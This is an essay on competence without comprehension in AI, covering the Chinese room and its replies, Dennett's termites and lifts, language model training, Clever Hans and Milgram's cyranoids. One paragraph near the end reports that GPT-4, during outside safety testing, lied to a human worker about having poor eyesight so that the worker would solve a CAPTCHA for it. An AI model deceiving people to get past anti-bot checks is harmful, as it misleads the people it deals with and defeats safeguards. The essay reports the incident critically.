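# Competence without comprehension in AI: thought experiments beyond the Chinese room

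## The Chinese room and what it means to say a system understands

Competence without comprehension is reliable success at a task by a system that does not understand what it is doing. A pocket calculator gets long division right every time, but hardly anyone thinks it knows what a number is. People are more troubled when the task itself looks like evidence of a mind, as when a machine takes in a story and answers questions about it correctly and in good prose. Nobody would doubt that a person who did this had understood the story. Many people doubt that the machine has, but have trouble saying what it lacks.

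Philosophers have mostly approached this puzzle through thought experiments, short invented cases in which a system gives the right answers but lacks anything that might pass for understanding. In these discussions, "competence" means success judged by behaviour alone. "Comprehension", or "understanding", means whatever the competent system is missing, and much of the disagreement arises because people have different views of what that is.

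The best-known case is the Chinese room of the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. The programs used "scripts", hand-built descriptions of what normally happens in a setting such as a restaurant. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some supporters claimed that the machine literally understood the story, and that its workings explained how people understand stories. Searle called this position "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying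 minds.

Searle tested the claim by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is alone in a locked room. He cannot read Chinese, or even reliably tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He has three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that no reader could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

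People also pass the man in the room stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Retellings often omit this part, as Searle's own 1999 summary does, but it is useful as a control. To people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he knows what the stories and questions are about only when they are in English.

The narrow argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs it, is short:

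1. If strong AI is true, there is some program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The opening premise only states the opponent's view, so the thought experiment has to carry the other one. In 1984 Searle put a more general argument on top of it. It uses the distinction between syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, and semantics, what the symbols mean:

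1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So no program, by itself, is enough for a mind.

Here the room supports step 3. Critics have attacked the move from "program" to "running computer", because a running computer is a physical thing with causes and effects, not just a list of rules. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the move with a cake: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody shows that step 4 needs more than the fact that programs are formal, but it does not explain which physical effects of running a program would amount to meaning.

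Searle argued against the idea that running the right program is enough for thinking, whatever runs it. He accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines and that brains think.

### The man who memorises the rulebook

Searle tried the example out on AI researchers before he published it. One common answer, known as the systems reply, was that the whole arrangement understands Chinese, even if the man does not. The man is only one part of the arrangement, much as a processor is only one part of a computer. The arrangement also includes the rulebook, the stock of symbols and the scratch paper with his calculations.

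Searle replies by putting the whole system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and the symbols, does every calculation in his head, and can work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle concludes, it does not understand Chinese either.

A defender can answer that the man's head now holds two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, which have little to do with each other. Searle thought the comparison absurd, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He argued that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute.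 He added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, so if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too.

The rejoinder is weakest where it infers that nothing in the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't. Other philosophers have strongly criticized this step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the objection by David Cole. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will not describe Searle's height or Searle's breakfast, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. Now suppose the same program also takes questions in Korean, and that the Korean replies reflect different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. If anyone understands the questions,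 there seem to be two minds that do, and neither is the man's. Cole and others conclude that running a program might create a distinct mind, as a games console creates a character with abilities the console lacks. On this "virtual mind" reply, the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that no mind created by the program understands it.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany a person's calculations without affecting that person's own awareness. He may be right, but this is an intuition that the critics do not share. The critics have found a real gap in Searle's argument, because premise 2 can be true while something other than Searle understands Chinese, and a supporter of strong AI can restate premise 1 to say only that running the program creates understanding somewhere. However, they have not given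 a positive reason to think that anything in the room does understand. The thought experiment therefore fails to prove that programs cannot produce understanding, though Searle is still right that good answers alone do not prove that they can.

### The computer inside a robot

Other critics, in what is known as the robot reply, conceded that the room does not understand Chinese but argued that a different machine could. They said the man in the room cannot know what the Chinese word for hamburger means because neither he nor the program has ever had any contact with hamburgers. If the computer were put in a robot with a camera to see and arms to move things, they argued, its symbols would be connected to the world. Such a robot could attach meanings to words as a child does, by looking and doing.

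Searle first pointed out that if the robot needs causal relations with the outside world in order to understand, then understanding is not just a matter of manipulating formal symbols, so the robot reply contradicts strong AI. He then repeated the thought experiment with the man inside the robot in place of its computer. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors in its arms and legs, but he doesn't know that. He is still only following rules for handling squiggles, and he understands no more than before.

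The debate over the robot reply has moved further than the one over the systems reply, largely because the view that reference depends on causal contact with things, and not only on what goes on in the head, became widespread at around the same time. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat and fed a simulated world could not mean "vat" by its word "vat", since the word would have no connection with actual vats. If this view is right, what the man inside the robot knows about the camera is irrelevant. Jerry Fodor had made a similar point in his original comment on Searle's paper, where he argued that a little man shuffling symbols may be the wrong sort of causal link between word and thing, but it does not follow that every link would fail.

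Tim Crane wrote in 1991, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the room's symbols might begin to have meaning if the outside world could affect the room, but that accepting this means conceding that thinking is not simply symbol manipulation. That seems about right. Searle's narrow conclusion that a program alone is not enough for understanding still stands. His further claim that sensors and motors would add nothing is much less secure, because it holds only if understanding is something the man in the room would have to notice.

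### Chess by written instructions

The idea of a person carrying out a program without knowing what it is for predates Searle's Chinese room. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out by hand. Turing wrote one that played chess. The operator looks up what to do, writes down a string such as "N–QB7" and passes it on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that a game is going on. During the war, Turing had written similar instructions for human "computers" who helped to break German ciphers without having to know what their calculations were for.

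ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* relates that Turing wrote the chess program with his friend David Champernowne and, because no machine of the day could run it, carried out its instructions himself, taking more than half an hour over each move. The program beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner. Unlike the operator in the Chinese room, Turing knew the rules of the game he was playing, but the procedure did not draw on that knowledge.

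Many readers who are sure that the Chinese room understands nothing will be less sure that nobody in this arrangement is playing chess, and some will say that the man and his instructions together play a weak game. One likely reason is that a chess move does not stand for anything beyond the board. The rules and the position settle whether it is legal and whether it is good. A Chinese sentence about a hamburger, however, refers to something outside the exchange of symbols, and the room seems to understand nothing because the operator has no contact with that thing. It therefore matters a good deal which competence a thought experiment uses.

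The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment built to lead its audience to a conclusion by intuition, without proving it step by step. He first applied the term to Searle's room as a criticism, as he recalls in Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*. He later used it for stories he admired, including Plato's cave, and for his own. The forum post *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects his advice on how to check an intuition pump. His method, which he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is to "turn all the knobs", which means changing the details one at a time to see whether the intuition survives. For the Chinese room, Dennett and Hofstadter listed what the system consists of, how accurate the computation is, how big the system is, who sits inside and how fast he works. Replacing Chinese with chess is another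 such change. If the verdict flips when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed, that detail was probably producing the verdict. Dennett thinks the room does badly on this test.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

Searle expected people to quibble over the word "understanding," and he agreed that it comes in degrees. He understood stories in English well, in French less well, in German less again, and in Chinese not at all. He said he needed only some clear cases, and that the computer's understanding was clearly zero. His reply deals with degrees, but not with the possibility that the word covers several different things. There are at least four, and a system might have plenty of one and none of another.

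In one sense, a person understands a word or an idea if she can apply it correctly in cases she has not met before, draw the right inferences from it and notice when it does not fit. Dennett gives the example, which *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes, of a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor." She may know that doctors make sick people better without knowing that someone could be a fake doctor. Her understanding will grow over the years, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes complete. This kind of understanding can be tested by observing behavior. Turing's 1950 proposal, that a computer able to pass for a human in typed conversation should count as intelligent, takes a similar approach.

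Understanding can also mean knowing what words refer to. Someone who understands "hamburger" in this sense knows that it is a word for hamburgers, not merely that it tends to appear near "bun". Grounding is the usual name for the connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that some existing programs did understand, partly on the grounds that the programs had learned to associate words with the things they denote, which the programs detected through sensory input.

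Understanding can also mean having an internal model of the subject. A system has what AI researchers now call a world model if some part of it mirrors the state or structure of what its inputs describe, and if it uses that part to produce its outputs. Schank used "understand" in roughly this sense in 1978, when he wrote that he meant his program could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. This is a claim about mechanism, so checking it requires looking inside the program. Schank later set a higher standard, and by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that no computer can understand when you tell it something.

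Finally, understanding can mean consciously experiencing meaning, as you do when you hear a sentence in a language you know but not when you hear noise. This experience may not be part of the ordinary notion of understanding, since people say that toddlers and dogs understand some language without first settling what, if anything, it is like for them.

Searle accepts that the room uses Chinese correctly. The story stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the room shows as much correct use as anyone could test for by passing notes under a door. He also allows it an internal model, since he lets the room have "any formal program you like", and a restaurant script is already a crude model of restaurants. He argues that neither is enough for understanding. Evidence of either one in a modern system, however good, would therefore not have changed his mind.

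In his 1980 paper, Searle identifies the missing element as reference, since the man knows what "hamburger" stands for but not what the Chinese word stands for. If only reference were missing, the robot reply should have worried Searle more than it did, because the robot's symbols are causally connected to hamburgers, yet he still says that nothing in it understands. The only thing left that could be missing is someone who is aware of what the symbols mean. Searle's evidence that this is missing also depends on consciousness, since it consists of what would seem obvious to the man in the room. The philosopher Larry Hauser has objected that "it seems to me that I understand nothing" does not entail "I understand nothing", because a person might understand without being able to tell. To answer this objection, Searle needs the conscious sense of understanding, or at least a sense in which one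 cannot grasp what a word refers to without being aware of it. By 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the change.

If understanding requires conscious experience, a being that behaved exactly like a fluent speaker but had no experiences would understand nothing, and no conversation could reveal this. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is a fair distinction, but it means no behavioural test can establish whether a system understands in his sense. The other senses are easier to investigate. Researchers can find out whether a system applies a concept correctly in unfamiliar cases and whether it keeps a model of what it is reading about. Reference falls between these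 cases, because what counts as evidence for it depends on which theory of reference one holds.

### How developers train a language model

The systems people now ask about are mostly large language models, and nobody writes their rules by hand as Schank's group wrote its scripts. A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. At the start those numbers are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then feed the network an enormous quantity of text, cut into words and fragments of words called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and a training algorithm adjusts all the numbers very slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens the forecasts become good, and since forecasting the next token of a proof or a detective story is easier for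 a system that can follow it, the network picks up a great deal besides spelling and grammar. Developers usually then train it on examples of helpful answers, on people's judgements about which answers they prefer, and finally on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. Many current models also learn from images. In principle, a man in a room could do the arithmetic using a printout of the finished numbers, though people disagree about whether he would still be a good picture of what the model does. His rulebook would contain only multiplications and additions, with no entry for "hamburger" and no script for restaurants, so researchers have to run experiments on the network to learn what it does with the word.

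## Termites and automatic lifts in Dennett's account of competence without comprehension

Dennett agreed with Searle that a system can do a job well and understand nothing about it, and he thought nature was full of such systems. Searle took this gap between performance and understanding as a reason to deny that programs could ever produce a mind, but Dennett thought that minds are built out of such mindless competence.

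Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" almost in passing in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), as a label that sceptics might insist on applying to clever machines. By the time he published *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in 2017, it had become one of his key slogans, according to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*.

The phrase "strange inversion" in the earlier title comes from Robert MacKenzie, an angry critic of Darwin. In 1868 he complained that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie meant this as a reductio, but Dennett thought it an excellent summary of the theory. Natural selection produces eyes and wings by copying, varying and discarding, and no step requires anyone to know what an eye is for.

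Dennett credited Turing with a matching inversion, that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is. Before Turing, computers were people, many of them women with degrees in mathematics. They knew what arithmetic was, but Turing saw that the work didn't depend on their knowing. His imaginary machine of 1936 reads one symbol at a time, and that symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. No single step requires any understanding. A long enough chain of these steps can still do arithmetic and, if the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis is right, any other calculation that a person could carry out by a definite procedure.

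The two inversions differ in that natural selection had no designer, whereas Turing understood arithmetic very well and designed his machine accordingly. Dennett's two best examples differ in the same way, since termites evolved and automatic lifts were designed by people who understood what the lifts had to do.

### The termite mound and the church

Some termite mounds closely resemble the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí planned the church in advance, and a workforce carried out his plans. In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Dennett called this top-down design with a charismatic boss. Termites build their mounds without a boss or a plan, as each insect responds to what is immediately around it, such as the scent on a pellet of soil that another termite has just put down.

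The mound still has its shape for good reasons. Its shafts and walls help keep the colony alive, and a biologist can explain how. In a passage quoted by Prospect, Dennett said that there are reasons for both structures, but only Gaudí had reasons. Dennett calls reasons that explain a design without anyone having thought of them "free-floating rationales". His 2009 paper compares the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds in a stream with a lobster trap, which has similar features for similar reasons. A patent application sets out the reasons for the trap's design, but the reasons for the sieve's design were not represented anywhere, in the larva or in the process that shaped it, until somebody studied it. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it does not need to know why either.

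### The lift and its missing operator

Dennett's lift example, from the 2017 book, adds a designer. Lifts once had human operators, who followed rules about how many people to let in, when to open the doors and which calls to answer first. An operator might understand why each rule existed or might only have learned the rule book, and passengers would reach their floors either way. Engineers then built lifts that did the job without an operator.

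Dennett traces what happens to the reasons behind a lift operator's actions when the lift is automated. The engineers first have to work out what a competent operator does and why. When they turn this into a program, they add comments, which are notes in ordinary language that tell other programmers what each piece of code is for. The software that translates the program into instructions for the machine discards these comments. The reasons are therefore in the engineers' heads and documents, but not in the lift. Its controller compares a weight reading with a stored number and keeps the doors open if the reading is too high. The number is there because overloaded lifts are dangerous, but nothing in the controller represents danger or passengers.

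The operator who has learned the rule book by heart is much like the man in the Chinese room, yet hardly anyone finds his case disturbing. A lift that takes you to the fourth floor has done everything you wanted. Its task, like the paper chess player's, doesn't seem to require reference to anything beyond the task itself. The example therefore shows that a job people used to do with understanding can be done without it, but not that answering questions about a story is a job of the same kind.

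### Building comprehension out of parts that have none

Dennett also compares the termites to the neurons in Gaudí's brain. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, none of which knows anything about churches. Its organisation looks more like a termite colony's than a building site's, since each neuron responds to its neighbours and none is in charge. If Gaudí understood what he was doing, his understanding somehow arose from parts that understood nothing.

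The 2009 paper makes the same argument, starting at the level of molecules. Cells contain trillions of what Dennett calls protein robots, which haul, proofread, cut and join. Nobody doubts any longer that such parts, which are not themselves alive, carry out growth, digestion and reproduction. Dennett asks why comprehension should be the only exception.

Most readers draw the opposite conclusion from Searle. If understanding always comes from parts that lack it, we should expect to find none in the man, the rule book or a single line of the program, whether or not the whole system understands. Dennett thus has a biological reason to take the systems reply seriously.

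Searle could accept all of this about neurons, though, since he held that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, which running a program would not reproduce. Dennett's point about parts shows that "no part understands" doesn't imply "the whole does not understand". It doesn't show that the right program is enough to turn uncomprehending parts into a comprehending whole, which is what Searle denied. Dennett's name for Searle and Penrose, "mind creationists", also isn't quite fair. It fits his definition, which covers anyone who thinks some aspects of the mind are forever out of reach of Turing machines, but Searle never appealed to anything outside nature.

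Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees. "There is no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found," he said in remarks reported by Big Think. He liked the word "sorta" for the cases in between, and said that he himself sorta understood Einstein's E = mc². In another talk, also on Big Think, he argued that comprehension is an effect of having many competences together. In his view, people who send their children to university to acquire comprehension and look down on drill wrongly suppose that comprehension is the source of competence.

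His 2009 paper gives an everyday model of how this might happen. A toolmaker draws a straight line with a straightedge, which an earlier toolmaker made with an earlier straightedge. The chain began with something crude, and over generations people used less straight edges to make straighter ones. This shows that gradual improvement can end in something that looks different in kind from its beginnings, but it doesn't show whether understanding developed that way.

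### Four grades of creature

Dennett described the range between a bacterium and a physicist by sorting creatures according to how they find out what works. *Experiments in artificial culture*, a paper on robots that imitate one another and tell stories, uses this scheme as its framework. It calls the scheme the tower of generate-and-test because at every level something produces variations, tests them and copies the survivors.

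All living things are Darwinian creatures. Their genes vary at random, and badly designed organisms die. Some are also Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. They try different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward, so an animal that survives a bad action can learn not to repeat it. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in their heads before they try it, using an internal model of their surroundings. Popper said this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead. At the top are Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who think with tools that others have made, such as numbers, maps and above all words. Dennett thought humans were the only full members of this group.

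The scheme gives "more comprehension" a definite meaning. Unlike a Skinnerian creature, a Popperian one can cope with a danger it has never met if its model is good enough. A Gregorian creature can also state its reasons, criticise them and borrow better ones. Dennett counted this as the big change because it let people describe the free-floating rationales that had been there all along.

A language model doesn't fit neatly on any floor of Dennett's tower. Its training resembles Skinnerian learning, because an algorithm strengthens whatever produced a good output. It also works with words and other thinking tools that people made, as a Gregorian creature does. But a system can store the products of human thought without being able to use them as people do, and Dennett's Gregorian creatures also have Popperian abilities, which a given network may or may not have.

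### What the Chinese room leaves to the imagination

Dennett's main objection to Searle's story was that it leads readers to picture the wrong program. In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, he gave a sample of the conversation the room would have to keep up. The questioner tells it a joke about an Irishman who finds a magic lamp and wishes for a pint of Guinness that refills itself however much he drinks. When the genie asks for his second wish, he asks for another one of those. The room replies that the joke is funny but that it finds ethnic jokes in bad taste. When pressed to explain the joke, it objects that one should never explain jokes, but then explains it.

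Dennett argued that a program able to hold such a conversation would need vast knowledge of the world, as well as knowledge of its own replies and how the questioner was likely to take them. Searle's reader imagines a man with some slips of paper and a few rules, sees no understanding there and assumes that adding more rules would change nothing. Dennett thought the argument depended entirely on this assumption. Nobody can imagine the billions of operations behind a single reply, so nobody can tell by introspection whether they would amount to understanding.

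Dennett was right that the Chinese room story hides the scale of the program, which is a reason to distrust the intuition it produces. But this doesn't show that the program understands, because a very large program might also understand nothing. Dennett also assumed that only a program with richly layered knowledge could produce such a conversation. Language models now explain jokes easily, and researchers have to check whether they contain anything like the layered knowledge he had in mind.

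### How much competence is enough?

Dennett denied that there is a line where competence becomes comprehension, so he could not say how much competence is enough. He did give a test for a related notion, belief, which *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains as the "intentional stance". You treat a system as if it had the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. If this reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and no simpler method works as well in practice, then the system really does have those beliefs. Dennett added a principle of economy, under which one can say that a thermostat wants to keep something constant, but not that it has beliefs about rooms or boilers, since nothing it does would distinguish those from other things.

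Frankish tried the test on ChatGPT, with questions about the novelist Balzac. The model answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. Frankish points out that he could expect this answer by treating the model as something that understood the question, but not by knowing how the network was built. Even on this generous approach, he concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform just one type of intentional action. So the test is easier to pass than Searle's, but a chatbot could pass it without having a mind like a person's.

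Dennett also had a rule for animals that is in tension with this. In the 2017 book he told researchers that if they can explain a competence "without appeal to comprehension", they should not credit the animal with any. This is sensible for cuckoos, but applied without restriction it would rule out comprehension altogether, because on Dennett's own account a full description of the neurons would explain Gaudí's competence without mentioning comprehension. The rule needs a limit on which explanations count, presumably those simple enough to help predict new behaviour. With that limit, comprehension depends on how flexible the competence is. An animal or a machine has more comprehension if it copes with more kinds of change, and for more of the right reasons.

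Many critics feel that this account leaves something out. A personal blog post, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2013), makes the complaint from a software perspective, objecting to "sorta" understanding on the ground that a circuit does only what its designers specified. That may be true of the lift, but it is a poor description of termites, which nobody specified, or of a trained network.

The philosophical version is harder to answer. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed the 2017 book in The New York Review of Books, admired it as a synthesis but thought Dennett was asking readers to deny something obvious, namely that they are directly aware of real subjective experiences. If understanding means consciously grasping a meaning, a theory about flexible behaviour is about something else. Dennett would have replied that consciousness has the same sort of history as everything else. In Tufts Now's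 *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), an interview about his memoir, he said he had never denied that consciousness was real, only that it was what people took it to be, and compared it to a card trick.

The critics are right about comprehension in the conscious sense. Dennett replaces the thing to be explained with something he considers more respectable, and only readers who accept his whole theory of consciousness will be satisfied. The critics have a much weaker case where comprehension means applying concepts correctly or keeping an internal model. These abilities plainly come in degrees, and Dennett's account of them describes what most people want to know when they ask whether a child has understood fractions.

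### Dennett on language models, and a model of Dennett

Dennett did not conclude that the machines of his own day comprehended much. He warned in the 2017 book that people would overestimate how much their new thinking tools understood and hand them authority too early. Six years later he told Tufts Now that language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". He mostly discussed trust in AI there, and did not address whether the models understand anything. It frightened him that people could now make "counterfeit people", as he called them in an essay for The Atlantic (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*), and he wanted the law to forbid it.

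In the same interview he repeated a story that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, had apparently worked out that it was being tested, evaded control and tricked a human into solving a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. OpenAI reported that outside testers were checking whether the model could gain resources on its own, and that it lied to a worker about having poor eyesight. But OpenAI did not describe it as detecting the test or escaping. Dennett seems to have read slightly too much comprehension into clever behaviour here, a mistake he had warned against for decades.

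By then Dennett had already taken part in an experiment on a model of himself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, further on Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Participants then tried to spot Dennett's answer among the five. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time, though the researchers had expected 80 per cent. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. A group of 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

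Dennett's account gives no reason to treat this as proof of comprehension. The model had been trained on his arguments, and each question called for a single short answer in a style he had used for fifty years. A student who had memorised enough of his books might do well too. The participants could not ask for an explanation, raise an objection or change the example, all of which the questioner in Dennett's Guinness conversation goes on to do.

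## Clever Hans and the speaker with an earpiece

The people who tried to tell Dennett's answers from a language model's could only read the answers they were given. Visitors to Clever Hans, a celebrated horse in Berlin, were in a similar position in 1904. They saw the horse give right answers and had to guess how it did so. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions under which Hans answered, and within about two months he had worked out how.

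Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. Von Osten had taught him for four years, rewarding him with bread and carrots, and showed him to visitors in a courtyard for free. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that visitors saw Hans tap out numbers with his right forefoot and nod or shake his head for yes and no. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He could give the factors of 28, spell words using a numbered table of letters, and indicate which note spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

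Many people suspected fraud, but von Osten made no money from the shows, and Hans also answered other people when his master was away. In September 1904 a group of 13 men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers prompt their animals, looked for deliberate signals and found none. Some naturalists decided that the horse could think. Others credited him with an extraordinary memory, or suggested that he was picking up smells, electricity through the ground, or rays from the questioner's brain.

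### How Pfungst tested the horse

If Hans was working out the answers himself, it should not have mattered whether the questioner knew them. Pfungst therefore set questions that nobody present could answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the total. They then told each other their numbers and repeated the question.

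| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of question to rule out tiredness or sulking as the cause of the failures, since either would have made Hans do badly on both kinds. He judged the few correct answers in the right-hand column to be luck. The one apparent exception was that Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 dates out of 14, but his keeper had been standing nearby and knew those four.

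Hans was evidently getting cues from the people around him, and Pfungst next tried to find out through which sense. He fitted the horse with large blinkers and stood where Hans could hear him but not see him. Hans strained to see him and may sometimes have succeeded, so Pfungst sorted the 102 tests into three groups. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the tests in which he could see the questioner, 6 per cent of those in which he certainly could not, and 18 per cent of the doubtful ones. He wore the blinkers in all three groups, so the blinkers themselves were not upsetting him.

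An earlier series with smaller blinkers shows how easily such a test can go wrong when the experimenter only partly removes the cue. Hans was right in 24 per cent of the 25 tests in which he apparently saw nobody, and in 72 per cent of the 39 in which it was unclear whether he could see anyone. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without any visual help, which would have been strong evidence for his intelligence.

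### The cue, and what happened when Pfungst moved it

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's tension eased, his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. Von Osten's movements were so slight that trained observers often missed them. Pfungst later played the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping for 25 people. All but two made the same kind of movement, though it seldom amounted to a millimetre.

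Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. He ran 26 tests of this kind, with similar results. Hans would also start tapping without being asked anything when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

The questioners' movements also explained the details that had seemed most intelligent. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because questioners leaned further forward when they expected one, and he tapped faster the further they leaned. Admirers had supposed he knew he had a long count ahead. When he seemed to begin an extra tap and then change his mind, the questioner's head-jerk had come slightly late. His accuracy on the number 7 rose from 53 to 96 per cent during his work with Pfungst, but only because Pfungst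 got better at giving the signal.

Von Osten said that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer because the horse could sense the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. This fits everything in the table above, but it can't explain why Hans tapped 14 for 3 plus 4, since Pfungst knew the answer was 7 and Hans could see him. That is why it was worth moving the cue as well as removing it. Removing the cue may make an animal fail by disturbing it in some other way, but if its answers also follow the cue to the wrong number, it is hard to think what else could be producing them.

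When Hans failed the first blinker tests, von Osten was furious with him. By the next day von Osten believed in the horse's intelligence as firmly as ever, and he later withdrew Hans from the experiments.

Hans was competent at reading posture, which his audience mistook for competence at arithmetic. He responded within about a third of a second to movements that a circus manager had looked for and missed, and he could do it from more than three metres away. But the numbers in the table are good evidence that he had no comprehension, in the sense of being able to apply a concept to new cases.

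### Why nobody can run this test on the Chinese room

Pfungst compared Hans's success with the cue present and with the cue removed. The people outside the Chinese room could ask questions to which they don't know the answers, hide their faces or leave the building, and the room would do as well as before. Searle stipulated that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, and the rulebook that determines them is inside the room. Taking away the rulebook would stop the answers, but this would show only that the room needs it. It wouldn't show that the rulebook was a substitute for understanding, just as a stroke that takes away someone's speech doesn't show that she never understood what she was saying.

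People who call a language model a Clever Hans are predicting that some cue gives it the answers and that it will do badly without that cue. A test can prove this wrong. Calling the model a Chinese room involves no prediction about its performance, so someone who does so could accept that it will pass every such test and still deny that it understands.

Animals can also pass tests that remove such cues. The psychologist Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues in Leipzig tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of some 200 objects. An experimenter laid out ten of the objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another, and the owner then asked him to fetch two of them, chosen at random. Rico brought back the right object 37 times out of 40. He made his choices out of his owner's sight, so he could not have been following the owner's movements, as Hans followed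 his questioners'. The result doesn't show how much a dog understands when it connects a sound with a toy.

### Milgram's cyranoids

Hans got his answers from the person asking the questions, but a speaker can also get them from somebody hidden. The social psychologist Stanley Milgram, better known for his experiments on obedience, worked on this idea from 1977 until his death in 1984. According to *Voices off*, a history of the project (Holmes and Pick, 2019), he took it from the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which the eloquent Cyrano whispers lines for a handsome but tongue-tied soldier to say to the woman they both love. In Milgram's version, a "source" sat in another room and spoke into a microphone. A second person, whom Milgram called a "cyranoid", heard the source through a small earpiece and repeated the words aloud to someone who didn't know about the arrangement.

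In Milgram's first formal experiment, 20 people each interviewed one of four cyranoids, who ranged from a 16-year-old schoolboy to a 32-year-old graduate student. Milgram supplied all the answers. Afterwards the interviewers rated the person they had met on qualities such as intelligence and sincerity, and said whether certain statements about the person were true. None of the 20 agreed with the statement that the person had been repeating messages received by radio. However, Holmes and Pick found in Milgram's papers that eight of them had suspected the person of working for the experimenters, which Milgram left out when he presented the results.

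Milgram then hired two boys of 11 and 12 from an acting school and had a panel of high school teachers interview them. None of the teachers doubted that the boys were speaking for themselves. Milgram had been hoping for questions about Freud or Wittgenstein, but some of the teachers kept to fractions and parts of speech. These teachers had decided in advance what to expect a boy of that age to know, so they never asked anything that might have revealed how much more the person speaking through his earpiece knew.

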